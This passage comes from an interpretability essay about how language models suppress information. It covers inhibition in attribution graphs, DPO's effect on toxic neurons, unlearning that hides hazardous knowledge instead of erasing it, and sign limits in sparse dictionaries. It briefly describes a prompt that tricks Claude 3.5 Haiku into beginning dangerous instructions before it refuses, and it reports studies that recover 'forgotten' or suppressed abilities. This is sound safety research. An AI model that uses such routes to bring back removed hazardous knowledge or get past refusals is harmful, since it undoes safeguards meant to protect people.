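If the source $s$ keeps the target $t$ inactive whenever $s$ is active, at least one of the two activations is always zero, and so is their product. The filter then changes a weight of −5 to 0, just as it would for two unrelated features. The more reliably $s$ inhibits $t$, the more of the weight the filter removes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure handles inhibition poorly.

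### Keeping a feature silent through attention

A feature can also stay inactive because the attention head that would activate it attends to other positions. S-inhibition heads cause this kind of attention redirection, which an attribution graph with frozen attention doesn't explain.

In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, freezing attention changed the result. Their prompt tricks Haiku into starting to give dangerous instructions, but after one sentence the model begins a new one with "However" and refuses to continue. In the graph, features for a new sentence promote "However", while one group of refusal features lowers it in favour of "I", which starts a direct refusal. Setting the new-sentence features to zero with attention frozen mostly made the model refuse directly. When attention could respond to the same change, the model kept complying with the request. The new-sentence features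 therefore helped the refusal mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect the graph had missed.

Kamath and colleagues traced this kind of effect to particular features, using the question about the colour of a banana. The concordance heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour is right and feed a feature for plausible properties. The discordance heads attend to it when the colour is wrong and feed a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active on only one version of the prompt. When the stated colour is yellow, the combination of "banana" and "yellow" lowers the discordance heads' attention score, so these heads contribute less to the feature for discordant statements. That feature can then stay inactive without any negative edge to it.

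The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers that are 5 apart were active at "23". Together with features for "5", they raised the concordance heads' attention score and lowered the discordance heads' score. With a 6 in place of the 5, both effects reversed. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23.

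The heads' weights fit this description. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive for the concordance heads and tend to be negative for the discordance heads. Negative eigenvalues lower the attention score between matching vectors, as in head 1.5 of GPT-2 small, so agreement between the two sides of a statement inhibits attention in the discordance heads.

Intervening on the concordance heads could change the answer from "no" to "yes", and intervening on the discordance heads could change it from "yes" to "no", but the first change took stronger interventions. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement and all have to be active for a "yes", while one active discordance head may be enough for a "no".

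### Counting excitatory and inhibitory edges

No one appears to have published a count of positive and negative edges in language models. The edges of an attribution graph have signs, but the standard measure of a feature's influence discards them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it by replacing each edge with its absolute value, or setting negative edges to zero, and then adding up all the paths to the output. Using absolute values counts two paths that cancel each other as influence, while setting negative edges to zero removes inhibition from the score.

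In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated sparse autoencoder features in Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of single cells, and measured how later features changed. Across four experiments, he found 96,892 edges with a large and consistent effect. Kendiukhov describes 65–89% of them as "inhibitory", but the paper's terms are easy to misread.

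In that study, an edge is inhibitory if ablating the source *lowers* the target. But if a feature becomes weaker when another is missing, the other feature was exciting it. For example, removing a feature for DNA repair weakened a later feature for the response to DNA damage, so the first feature supports the second. Kendiukhov's own explanation is that later features lose activation because they depend on the ones removed, which also describes excitation. The edges that the study calls "excitatory" are the ones where ablation releases the target from suppression. In the terms used here, the figures are therefore the other way round:

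| Model and cells | Edges | Excitation (ablation lowers the target) | Inhibition (ablation raises the target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, one leukaemia cell line | 52,116 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| The same, with a dictionary trained on many tissues | 8,298 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geneformer, cells from many tissues | 5,098 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| scGPT, cells from many tissues | 31,380 | 65.5% | 34.5% |

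About a quarter of all the edges are inhibitory by this definition. Unlike a standard attribution graph, ablation can detect a target that is inactive until the source is removed. But it measures total effects, including those that pass through other features, so a target's activation may rise even if the source doesn't directly inhibit it. The rescaling that causes some self-repair could also look like release from inhibition. Kendiukhov ablated only 90 to 120 features in each experiment, and the models were trained on gene activity instead of text, so we can't infer from the proportions how common inhibition is in a language model.

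## Is suppressed information gone?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises Michael Jordan, its "can't answer" features are nearly inactive, but they activate again when it is asked about a stranger. Negative writes, activation inhibition and attention redirection all happen within a single run of the model and don't change its weights.

Suppressed information often remains in the activations. When the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", the vector at "John" doesn't change. An inhibited neuron writes nothing, but the signals that would have excited it are still in the residual stream. A negative write removes information only if it exactly cancels what is there. If the write is too small, some of the original direction remains, and if it always overshoots, it leaves a negative amount, which is just as informative.

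Whether information still affects the output is therefore a different question from whether anyone can still read it from the activations or weights. To read activations, researchers often train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes

$$f(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

from an activation vector $h$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
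|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | The information reaches the output | Whether other prompts give the same result |
| Train a probe | The information is readable at that layer and position | Whether the model uses it |
| Change the activations and watch the output | The model uses what the researcher changed | Whether other copies exist |
| Restore the behaviour with a small change to the model | The weights still contain most of what it needs | Whether the change taught the model something new |

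Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. A model that answers wrongly may still contain the information, and a probe may fail because it is applied to the wrong layer or because the information isn't arranged along a single direction.

### Preference training and toxic text

Unlike a single run, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could remove something for good. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined whether it does, using GPT-2 medium and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of continuations, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$:

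$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

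They first trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors resembled the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promote insults and swear words. Subtracting a multiple of one neuron's output vector from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so that vector affects what the model writes.

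DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, yet it hardly changed the model's weights, including those of the toxic neurons. All of them kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. DPO had instead produced activation inhibition, by changing the residual stream that reached the toxic neurons so that it activated them less.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many earlier neurons, most of them inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. Suppose the activation is −0.1 and training changes the neuron's output vector by $-0.001u$. The neuron then adds $0.0001u$ more than before, and a thousand such neurons together add $0.1u$ more. Most of the output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the stream, as this explanation predicts.

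The team also restored the toxicity to its original level, which confirms that the model had kept the ability. But this doesn't show that DPO's main effect was to quiet the toxic neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that claim in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO and measured toxicity again. The table gives the resulting drop as a share of the drop from DPO itself, calculated from the paper's toxicity scores. A neuron is "toxic" if its output vector has a positive dot product with the probe's direction, and "anti-toxic" if the dot product is negative.

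| Neurons set to their activations after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 most similar to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toxic neurons with positive activations | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| The same, plus anti-toxic neurons with negative activations | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| All four combinations of direction and sign | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

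Every group except the one in the first row includes only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. Dampening the most toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the effect. In three of the models, anti-toxic neurons with negative activations explain much more of it. Such a neuron adds a negative multiple of an anti-toxic vector, which makes the text slightly more toxic. DPO raises the neuron's activation, which shrinks this contribution.

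The four groups aren't specialised circuits. In the larger models, each contains between 20% and 30% of the neurons whose contribution fell, about what random signs would produce. Together they include every neuron that DPO made less toxic and leave out the 42–48% that it made more toxic, which is probably why changing all four groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. The shares also can't simply be added together. In Mistral, 256 neurons had a larger effect than the roughly 70,000 in the next row. Self-repair may also hide part of a small group's effect.

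In both studies, DPO spreads a small change over the whole network and leaves the toxic directions in place. To explain how this lowers toxicity, Lee and colleagues emphasised the inhibition of a few neurons' activations. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that small reductions in what a great many neurons write along the toxicity direction matter more, at least in the larger models. Both studies rely on a single toxicity direction, but when Yang and colleagues tried three in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could count as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

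### Unlearning as hiding

DPO rewards a model for writing different text, so there is little reason to expect it to erase anything. *Machine unlearning* alters a trained model with the aim of erasing particular knowledge, such as dangerous or private information. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. It comes with a *forget corpus*, the text that a method trains the model to forget. If the model's score falls to 25%, the level of random guessing, the method appears to have worked.

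Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been made to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP by various methods, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The main figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. When choosing a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the wording of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

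Random guessing would put the right answer first only about a quarter of the time, so those 14 models had kept a good deal of the knowledge. The other nine may have lost it, or they may still have it in a form that this measure misses too.

Many of the benchmark's answers may not be in the forget corpus, so it is unclear which ones the methods should have removed. *SHRED* (2026) searched the corpus for keywords of at least seven characters from each right answer and found one or more for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of those matches were coincidences, though the search probably also missed some real matches because it skipped shorter words. A fact from outside the corpus may remain in the model because the method never targeted it, so its presence isn't necessarily a sign of suppression. But if the model also stops choosing the right letter on questions about such facts,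 the method is blocking answers that it had no means of erasing.

Other work suggests that unlearned knowledge often survives. Researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though a maximum doesn't show how a typical method performs. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge survives partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

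Knowledge is also hard to remove because it is spread out. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by their outputs and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 test facts, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网.

Dictionary features present a similar difficulty. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models fail biology questions from WMDP by changing features related to biology. Setting the features to zero was ineffective. One likely reason is that other features, or parts of the activation that the dictionary misses, carry the same information. The models failed some of the questions only when the features were set to negative values, which pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of just removing the features.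 This intervention suppresses the knowledge but does not erase it, because it changes activations during a run and leaves the knowledge in the weights.

It may be easier to keep knowledge separate, or out of the model, than to find and delete it later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens out of the training data can shape a model's abilities at scale, even with imperfect labels. Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a method called GRAM, which adds a group of extra neurons for each category of dual-use knowledge and updates only that group when the model learns from data in that category, so that developers can later remove the group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models.

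### Telling a model to avoid a concept

People who try not to think of a white bear may find that they think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in models that a prompt tells to avoid a concept. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote 136 contexts, each in five versions:

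| Version | Prompt | Answers from Llama-3.1-8B that contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Doesn't refer to the concept | 10.0% |
| Mentioned | Names the concept | 48.3% |
| Direct suppression | Names the concept and forbids it | 0% |
| Indirect suppression | Forbids it by description, such as "large white mammal in arctic regions" | 0% |
| Unrelated suppression | Forbids a different concept | 12.3% |

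The instruction makes the word appear less often in the output than when the prompt doesn't mention it at all. To test whether the concept also disappears from the activations, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes in every layer to distinguish text that evokes each concept from similar text that doesn't.

A probe could still read the concept under suppression. When the probe read the average activation over all positions, its score was up to 0.632 higher under direct suppression than when the concept was absent. At the last position alone, the difference peaked at 0.278 in layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. Under indirect suppression, the peak differences with averaged activations were 0.481 to 0.526 across Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In all three models, the concept was most readable when the prompt mentioned it, less so when the prompt forbade it, and least when it was absent.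 A true white bear effect would make the concept most readable when forbidden, which Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't consistently find.

Most of this is what we would expect if the probe only detected that the prompt refers to the concept. An average over all positions includes the words "white bear". The difference for direct suppression was largest in layer 1, where the vectors still mostly represent individual words. The indirect prompts avoid naming the concept, but a description of a large white arctic mammal still refers to a polar bear. The experiment didn't include a version with the same description and no prohibition, so we can't tell whether forbidding a concept makes it more or less readable than referring to it does.

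Scores are lower under suppression than under mention, but this difference is ambiguous too. When the prompt mentions a concept, Llama uses the word in almost half of its answers, and a model writing about white bears will keep representing them. The last position is more informative, because the model predicts the next word from it. The early peak and later decline there could mean that later layers suppress the concept, or that predicting the next word no longer requires it.

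The evidence that the concept influences the answer is weaker than the evidence that a probe can read it. Forbidding a concept made answers slightly closer in meaning to it than leaving it out of the prompt did, by 0.012 on a similarity score. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. But a prompt that raises a subject tends to produce text related to it. Average attention to the words for the concept didn't differ significantly between direct and unrelated suppression ($p = 0.55$), though some attention heads attended to them more when the prompt forbade the concept than when it only mentioned it.

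A probe can also find information that the model never uses. It learns whatever direction separates its two sets of examples, and the model may have no later component that reads that direction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list among the field's difficulties that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Ramnauth and Scassellati likewise say that their experiments don't establish whether the representation helps the model obey the instruction or merely accompanies it.

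Researchers could help separate these possibilities by canceling the concept's direction during a run and checking whether the forbidden word returns. Copy suppression is a precedent, since head 10.7 has to detect a prediction of "love" before it can lower it. If a model avoids a forbidden word in the same way, removing the representation should weaken the avoidance. But the same direction may also promote the word, so the test would have to remove it only from the suspected suppressor's input, as in the experiment on the heads that erase head 0.2's output.

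## Do non-negative feature dictionaries hide suppression?

To test whether a model uses a representation to suppress a word, researchers must first find that representation, and many look for it with sparse dictionaries. Most of these dictionaries, including the one behind the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, allow only zero or positive activations, which might hide suppression in several ways. The dictionary might be unable to show that a component lowers something. It might split a concept with two opposite sides into separate features. It also gives an inhibited feature an activation of zero, the same as a feature that is irrelevant to the text.

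### Negative writes and their labels

A feature can lower a token's logit even though its activation can't be negative, because its direction can have a negative dot product with the token's unembedding vector. Feature $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, so its direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is $f_i\,(W_U[t]\cdot d_i)$. If the activation $f_i$ is 3 and the dot product is −2, the feature lowers the logit by 6.

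Trained dictionaries contain many such features. One in Haiku's late layers lowers the logit of "Austin" just as the model is about to name the capital of Texas. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a larger group in a sparse autoencoder for the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they listed the 100 tokens it raises most and the 100 it lowers most. For 114 features, at least 90% of the tokens in one of these lists started with the same character. The paper calls these "alphabet" features and says they boost or suppress tokens by first letter. It doesn't report how many do each, and its list of feature types mentions only promotion for this group.

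That omission is easy to make because researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most. The displays that Ameisen and colleagues built also list the tokens that each feature most promotes and inhibits, but these lists are mainly informative for late layers. A feature in an earlier layer may subtract from a direction that later layers use without lowering the logits of any recognisable set of tokens.

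The excerpts that activate a feature can, on their own, even suggest the opposite of what it does. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons in GPT-2 fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. If the "Austin" feature behaves the same way, "Austin" will follow many of the excerpts that activate it, and a reader could reasonably label the feature "say Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake with arithmetic. They thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5, because of what followed it in the excerpts. Plotting features over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 showed what they respond to, but there is no complete set of cases like this for "Austin". The team generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but doesn't report how often either kind is wrong about the direction of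 an effect.

A dictionary trained on the residual stream can miss a negative write because it encodes the sum of all writes so far. Suppose the stream contains $4d$ and a head writes $-3d$. The activation of the feature for $d$ falls from 4 to 1, whether or not the dictionary allows negative activations. To see the −3, a researcher has to compare the layers or apply a dictionary to the head's own output.

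### One axis, two features

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that the restriction does its damage by splitting concepts. Many concepts, they say, lie on an axis with two meaningful directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If $d$ points towards "male", a signed dictionary can represent any position on the axis as $\alpha d$, with a negative $\alpha$ for "female". A non-negative dictionary needs a second feature that points the other way:

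$$\alpha d = \max(\alpha, 0)\,d + \max(-\alpha, 0)\,(-d)$$

For $\alpha = -3$, the "male" feature has an activation of 0 and the "female" feature has an activation of 3.

Zhu and colleagues also show that sparsity doesn't require non-negative activations. They derive a dictionary's encoder as one step of an algorithm that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations. The penalty may depend on the sum of the activations or on how many are active. The standard activation functions (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations) each correspond to a penalty of this kind plus a separate rule that no activation may be negative. Their AbsTopK dictionary keeps the penalty but drops the rule.

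But they overstate the restriction when they say it discards half of the representation space. The two sides of the equation are the same vector, and the split version is just as sparse because at most one of its two features is active at a time. It does need an extra dictionary entry. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that if a fraction $p$ of all features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only $1 - p/2$ times as many entries as a non-negative one. With 10% of features in pairs, it saves 5% of the entries.

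They tested this on artificial data built from random axes, with positive or negative amounts along each axis. They calculated the factor needed to scale the dictionary's estimate of each amount to the true one, separately for positive and negative amounts. A perfect dictionary has a factor of 1, and the table shows the average distance from 1.

| Dictionary | Entries | Error for positive amounts | Error for negative amounts |
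|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 128 | 0.440 | 1.051 |
| Non-negative | 256 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Signed | 128 | 0.039 | 0.055 |

The non-negative dictionary does badly when it has too few entries, especially on one side of the axes, much as Zhu and colleagues warn. With twice as many entries, its reconstruction error differs from the signed dictionary's by less than 0.1%. Splitting therefore loses information only when entries are scarce. They may well be scarce in practice, since Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know.

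Even with enough entries, splitting each axis into two non-negative features changes how suppression appears. Suppose one input contributes −3 along the male–female axis, where positive means "male", and another contributes +2, for a total of −1. In a signed dictionary, a single feature has an activation of −1, with edges of −3 and +2. In a split dictionary, the "female" feature has an activation of 1, with edges of +3 and −2, and the "male" feature is inactive. The input that favours "male" appears only as inhibition of "female". If the total were positive, that input would appear as excitation of "male". The number of negative edges in a non-negative dictionary therefore depends partly on which half of each axis is active.

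### Opposed pairs in trained dictionaries

Real dictionaries do contain opposed pairs, particularly among *dense* features, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. To find the pairs, they compared the features' encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$ and gave each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\left[\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\right]$$

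If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but the team found none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The link between density and opposition appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries.

Sun and colleagues took the directions spanned by the dense features out of Gemma's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features didn't have this effect. So the dense features reflect signals in the model itself that vary on a large share of tokens, and the dictionary often uses two features to describe one such signal.

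*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains when a pair should form. A dictionary adds a constant vector $b$ to every reconstruction. One non-negative feature can cover a whole axis if $b$ is at one end of it, but the dictionary needs a pair if $b$ is in the middle. Training favours whichever arrangement has the lower average activation. The next table gives my worked example, for a signal that takes only the values −2, 0 and +2.

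| Share of tokens at −2, 0, +2 | Average activation, one feature starting from −2 | Average activation, opposed pair starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The pair has the lower penalty in the first row, and the single feature has the lower penalty in the second. Dorrell proves that, for a single axis and a weak penalty, the best value of $b$ is the median. If more than half of the tokens sit at one extreme, the median is that extreme and one feature is enough. Otherwise the best solution is an opposed pair, and more than two features never help. Because $b$ is at the median, neither member of a pair should be active on more than half of the tokens, which matches the dense features that Sun and colleagues found.

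An opposed pair therefore suggests that some quantity varies on both sides of its median. The quantity need not be a concept with a natural opposite. In one text, a pair in Gemma's layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another text the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards each side of such pairs and used a language model to judge which side's excerpts the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judgement was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases when the excerpts came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These pairs work as an axis within one text, but the meaning of the two ends changes between texts.

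One pair of features does capture a form of suppression. Its combined activation closely follows the entropy of Gemma's predictions. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the final rescaling was held fixed. GPT-2's entropy neurons also reduce confidence through this rescaling, so a non-negative dictionary can capture a suppressive mechanism even when it splits the signal across two features.

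Evidence that dictionaries break up many nameable opposites is much weaker. Wieciech and colleagues took 30 pairs of nearly opposite features from non-negative dictionaries for Pythia 1B and SmolLM3-3B. They showed excerpts for each side to two language-model judges without saying where the excerpts came from. The judges rated the two sides as unrelated in 63% of these pairs and 65% of random pairings. Clear opposition was also rare within single signed features, appearing in 2 of 135. The judges' ratings agreed only moderately, and they found a connection in only 75% of control items whose excerpts all came from the same side of one feature, so they probably missed some real opposites.

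The team also changed each feature's activation and measured how the next-token probabilities moved. On their scale, 1 means the two sides have exactly opposite effects and −1 means they have the same effect. Single signed features averaged 0.83, while the pairs scored between −0.71 and −0.38. Pushing the model both ways along a random direction gave −0.49 to −0.35, because both pushes made its predictions worse. These pairs therefore don't behave like one signed axis split in two. The dense pairs in Gemma may be different, since Sun and colleagues could steer in two directions with some of them.

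### An inhibited feature reads as zero

Splitting leaves both sides of an axis in the dictionary. Complete inhibition removes a feature from view. Take a feature with a default input of +4 and a ReLU activation:

| Default input | Inhibiting input | Sum | Activation | What the attribution graph contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | The feature |
| +4 | −3 | 1 | 1 | The feature and an edge of −3 |
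| +4 | −6 | −2 | 0 | Neither the feature nor the edge of −6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The graph shows an inhibiting input only if its target feature stays active. If the input silences the target, the graph looks the same as if that feature had never been relevant. When the target is the feature that makes a model decline to answer, the graph leaves out the edge of −6, which is the reason the model answers.

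The graph can also omit the feature that caused the inhibition. Researchers prune a graph by keeping the features with the strongest paths to the output. If a feature's only effect was to suppress the missing one, it has no such path.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressed feature may be key to an answer. A researcher can add one to a graph by hand, but only if they already suspect that it matters, and a main attraction of the method is that it lets people explore without a hypothesis. There are also very many inactive features to search. The biggest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on a token. The rest are inactive, presumably in most cases because nothing in the text excites them.

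Allowing negative activations would solve only part of this. Inputs of +4 and −4 still add up to zero in a signed dictionary, and most signed dictionaries also set small negative values to zero to stay sparse. For a transcoder, zero may even be the accurate value. An inhibited ReLU neuron writes nothing, so a feature that responded to the sum of −2 by writing $-2d$ would describe a write that the model never makes. But the zero doesn't show what the feature would have done without the inhibition. Drawing only active features therefore hides more suppression than banning negative activations does.

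### Pruning and sign

Negative edges between active features are much less likely to be hidden. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it using their unsigned measure of influence, which divides each edge's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. If a feature has inputs of +5, −3 and +0.5, their shares are 59%, 35% and 6%. The −3 ranks second, but would rank last by signed value. The algorithm keeps the features that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

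Pruning with these settings keeps about a tenth of a graph's nodes and about one in 500 of its edges. A large negative edge is as likely to be kept as an equally large positive one on a similar path. This is why the graph for Michael Jordan still showed the negative edges from basketball features to the "football" logit.

Later work has kept both conventions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes only active features and drops edges whose absolute value is below a cutoff. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model, reports features whose negative edges suppress a competing concept. Switching the image from one concept to the other required changing both the features for the original concept and the features suppressing the alternative.

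Some suppression disappears from the graph before pruning starts, because each edge is the sum of every route from its source to its target, through the residual stream and all the attention heads. In the earlier example, a copying head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head subtracts 1.4. If both carry information from the word "Mary", the graph has a single edge of +0.6. A signed dictionary would have the same problem, because the cancellation comes from adding the routes together. Listing each head's contribution separately would avoid it.

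### Filtering weights by co-occurrence

An attribution graph describes one prompt and leaves out features that are silent on it. The weight between two features exists whether or not either is active, so it can reflect suppression that the graph misses. However, the filter that Ameisen and colleagues use against accidental weights keeps mainly pairs that are active together, so it also removes the weight from a feature to a target that it reliably silences. Averaging many attribution graphs has the same flaw, since a silent target contributes no edges to the average.

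The team sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Among large negative weights, the distribution for these pairs differed noticeably from the distribution for all pairs. The team didn't find this surprising, because a strongly negative weight may guarantee that the target stays off. But many of the very largest positive weights also joined features that were never active together. Inhibition can't explain those weights, so large accidental weights seem to be common. A large negative weight between features that are never active together could therefore be an accident too.

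For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues instead kept every feature active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems and looked at the unadjusted weights between them. This filter keeps an inhibitory weight between two features that are both involved in addition but never active on the same problem. The method only works where researchers can define a narrow set of prompts in advance.

Searching for pairs of features that are never active together wouldn't be a reliable way to find inhibition either, because sparse dictionaries create such pairs themselves. In Dorrell's example, a dictionary that activates both a "dog" and a "labrador" feature for a labrador incurs the sparsity penalty twice. Dorrell shows that an optimal non-negative dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another one is. It may instead have one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs.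 These two features would never be active together, even if nothing in the model inhibits the general idea of a dog when the text mentions a labrador. In a GPT-2 small dictionary, none of about 14 million pairs violated the condition behind Dorrell's result.

### Measuring what is missing

None of these studies measures how much of a model's suppression a non-negative dictionary misses. The closest is a check Ameisen and colleagues ran on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in a graph and compared the change in later features with the influence the graph predicted, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72. But they divided each change by the later feature's original activation, which excludes features that were at zero, and ignored whether the change was up or down. The check therefore provides little evidence about inhibition and none about features that ablation would release from suppression.

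The proposed search for such features could fill the gap. For direct connections, it only requires subtracting an edge from an inactive feature's input and checking whether the result passes the threshold. In the example above, removing the −6 raises the input from −2 to 4. Counting such cases over many prompts would give a first estimate of how much inhibition the graphs leave out. The estimate would be too low wherever a feature has two inhibitors that are each strong enough to keep it inactive alone. With inputs of +4, −6 and −6, removing either inhibitor still leaves the sum at −2.

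Negative writes are easier to test because researchers have already measured some of them. For example, direct logit attribution measures how much head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit for "love" after "All's fair in love and". One could build an attribution graph for the same prompt with a non-negative dictionary and check how much of that reduction appears in the graph's negative edges. Repeating the test with a signed dictionary of equal quality would separate the suppression hidden by the non-negativity constraint from the suppression hidden by the summed edges.

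## Which dictionaries and methods keep the sign, and what do they find?

Signed dictionaries are older than the non-negative ones that most researchers now use. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field modelled patches of photographs as sums of a few learned patterns, an approach called *sparse coding*. Each pattern could have a positive or negative coefficient, so the same pattern could represent a light bar on a dark background or a dark bar on a light one. Sparse autoencoders replaced sparse coding's slow search for the best coefficients with a single pass through an encoder, and most of them don't allow negative coefficients.

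### Where the non-negativity comes from

Suppose the columns of a matrix $D$ are the dictionary's directions. Sparse coding looks for the code $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|x - (Dz + b)\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty $R$ is high for codes with many or large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One standard method alternates between two steps. It changes the code to reduce the error, which gives some vector $u$, and then applies the *proximal operator*, which looks for a code near $u$ with a lower penalty:

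$$\text{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac12\,\|z-u\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

Zhu and colleagues run one iteration of this method from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, which gives $\text{prox}_{\lambda R}(D^\top(x-b))$. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has the same form, except that its matrix and bias are learned freely. The proximal operator serves as the activation function, so each penalty gives a different activation function.

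The three common ones follow from short calculations on a single number $u$:

- **ReLU.** The penalty is the size of the activation, and the activation can't be negative. Minimising $\tfrac12(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$ over $z \ge 0$ gives $\max(u-\lambda, 0)$. This is a ReLU with a shift that the encoder's bias can absorb.
- **JumpReLU.** The penalty is a fixed cost $\lambda$ for being active at all. Setting $z = 0$ costs $u^2/2$ and keeping $z = u$ costs $\lambda$, so it pays to keep a positive $u$ if it is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
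- **TopK.** At most $k$ activations may differ from zero. Dropping $u_i$ costs $u_i^2/2$, so the best choice is to keep the $k$ largest positive values.

None of these penalties needs the rule against negative activations. Without it, the same calculations give two-sided versions:

| Penalty | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the activations | ReLU | Shrink every value towards zero by $\lambda$, from either side |
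| Number of active features | JumpReLU | Keep $u$ if $\lvert u\rvert$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
| At most $k$ active features | TopK | Keep the $k$ values furthest from zero (AbsTopK) |

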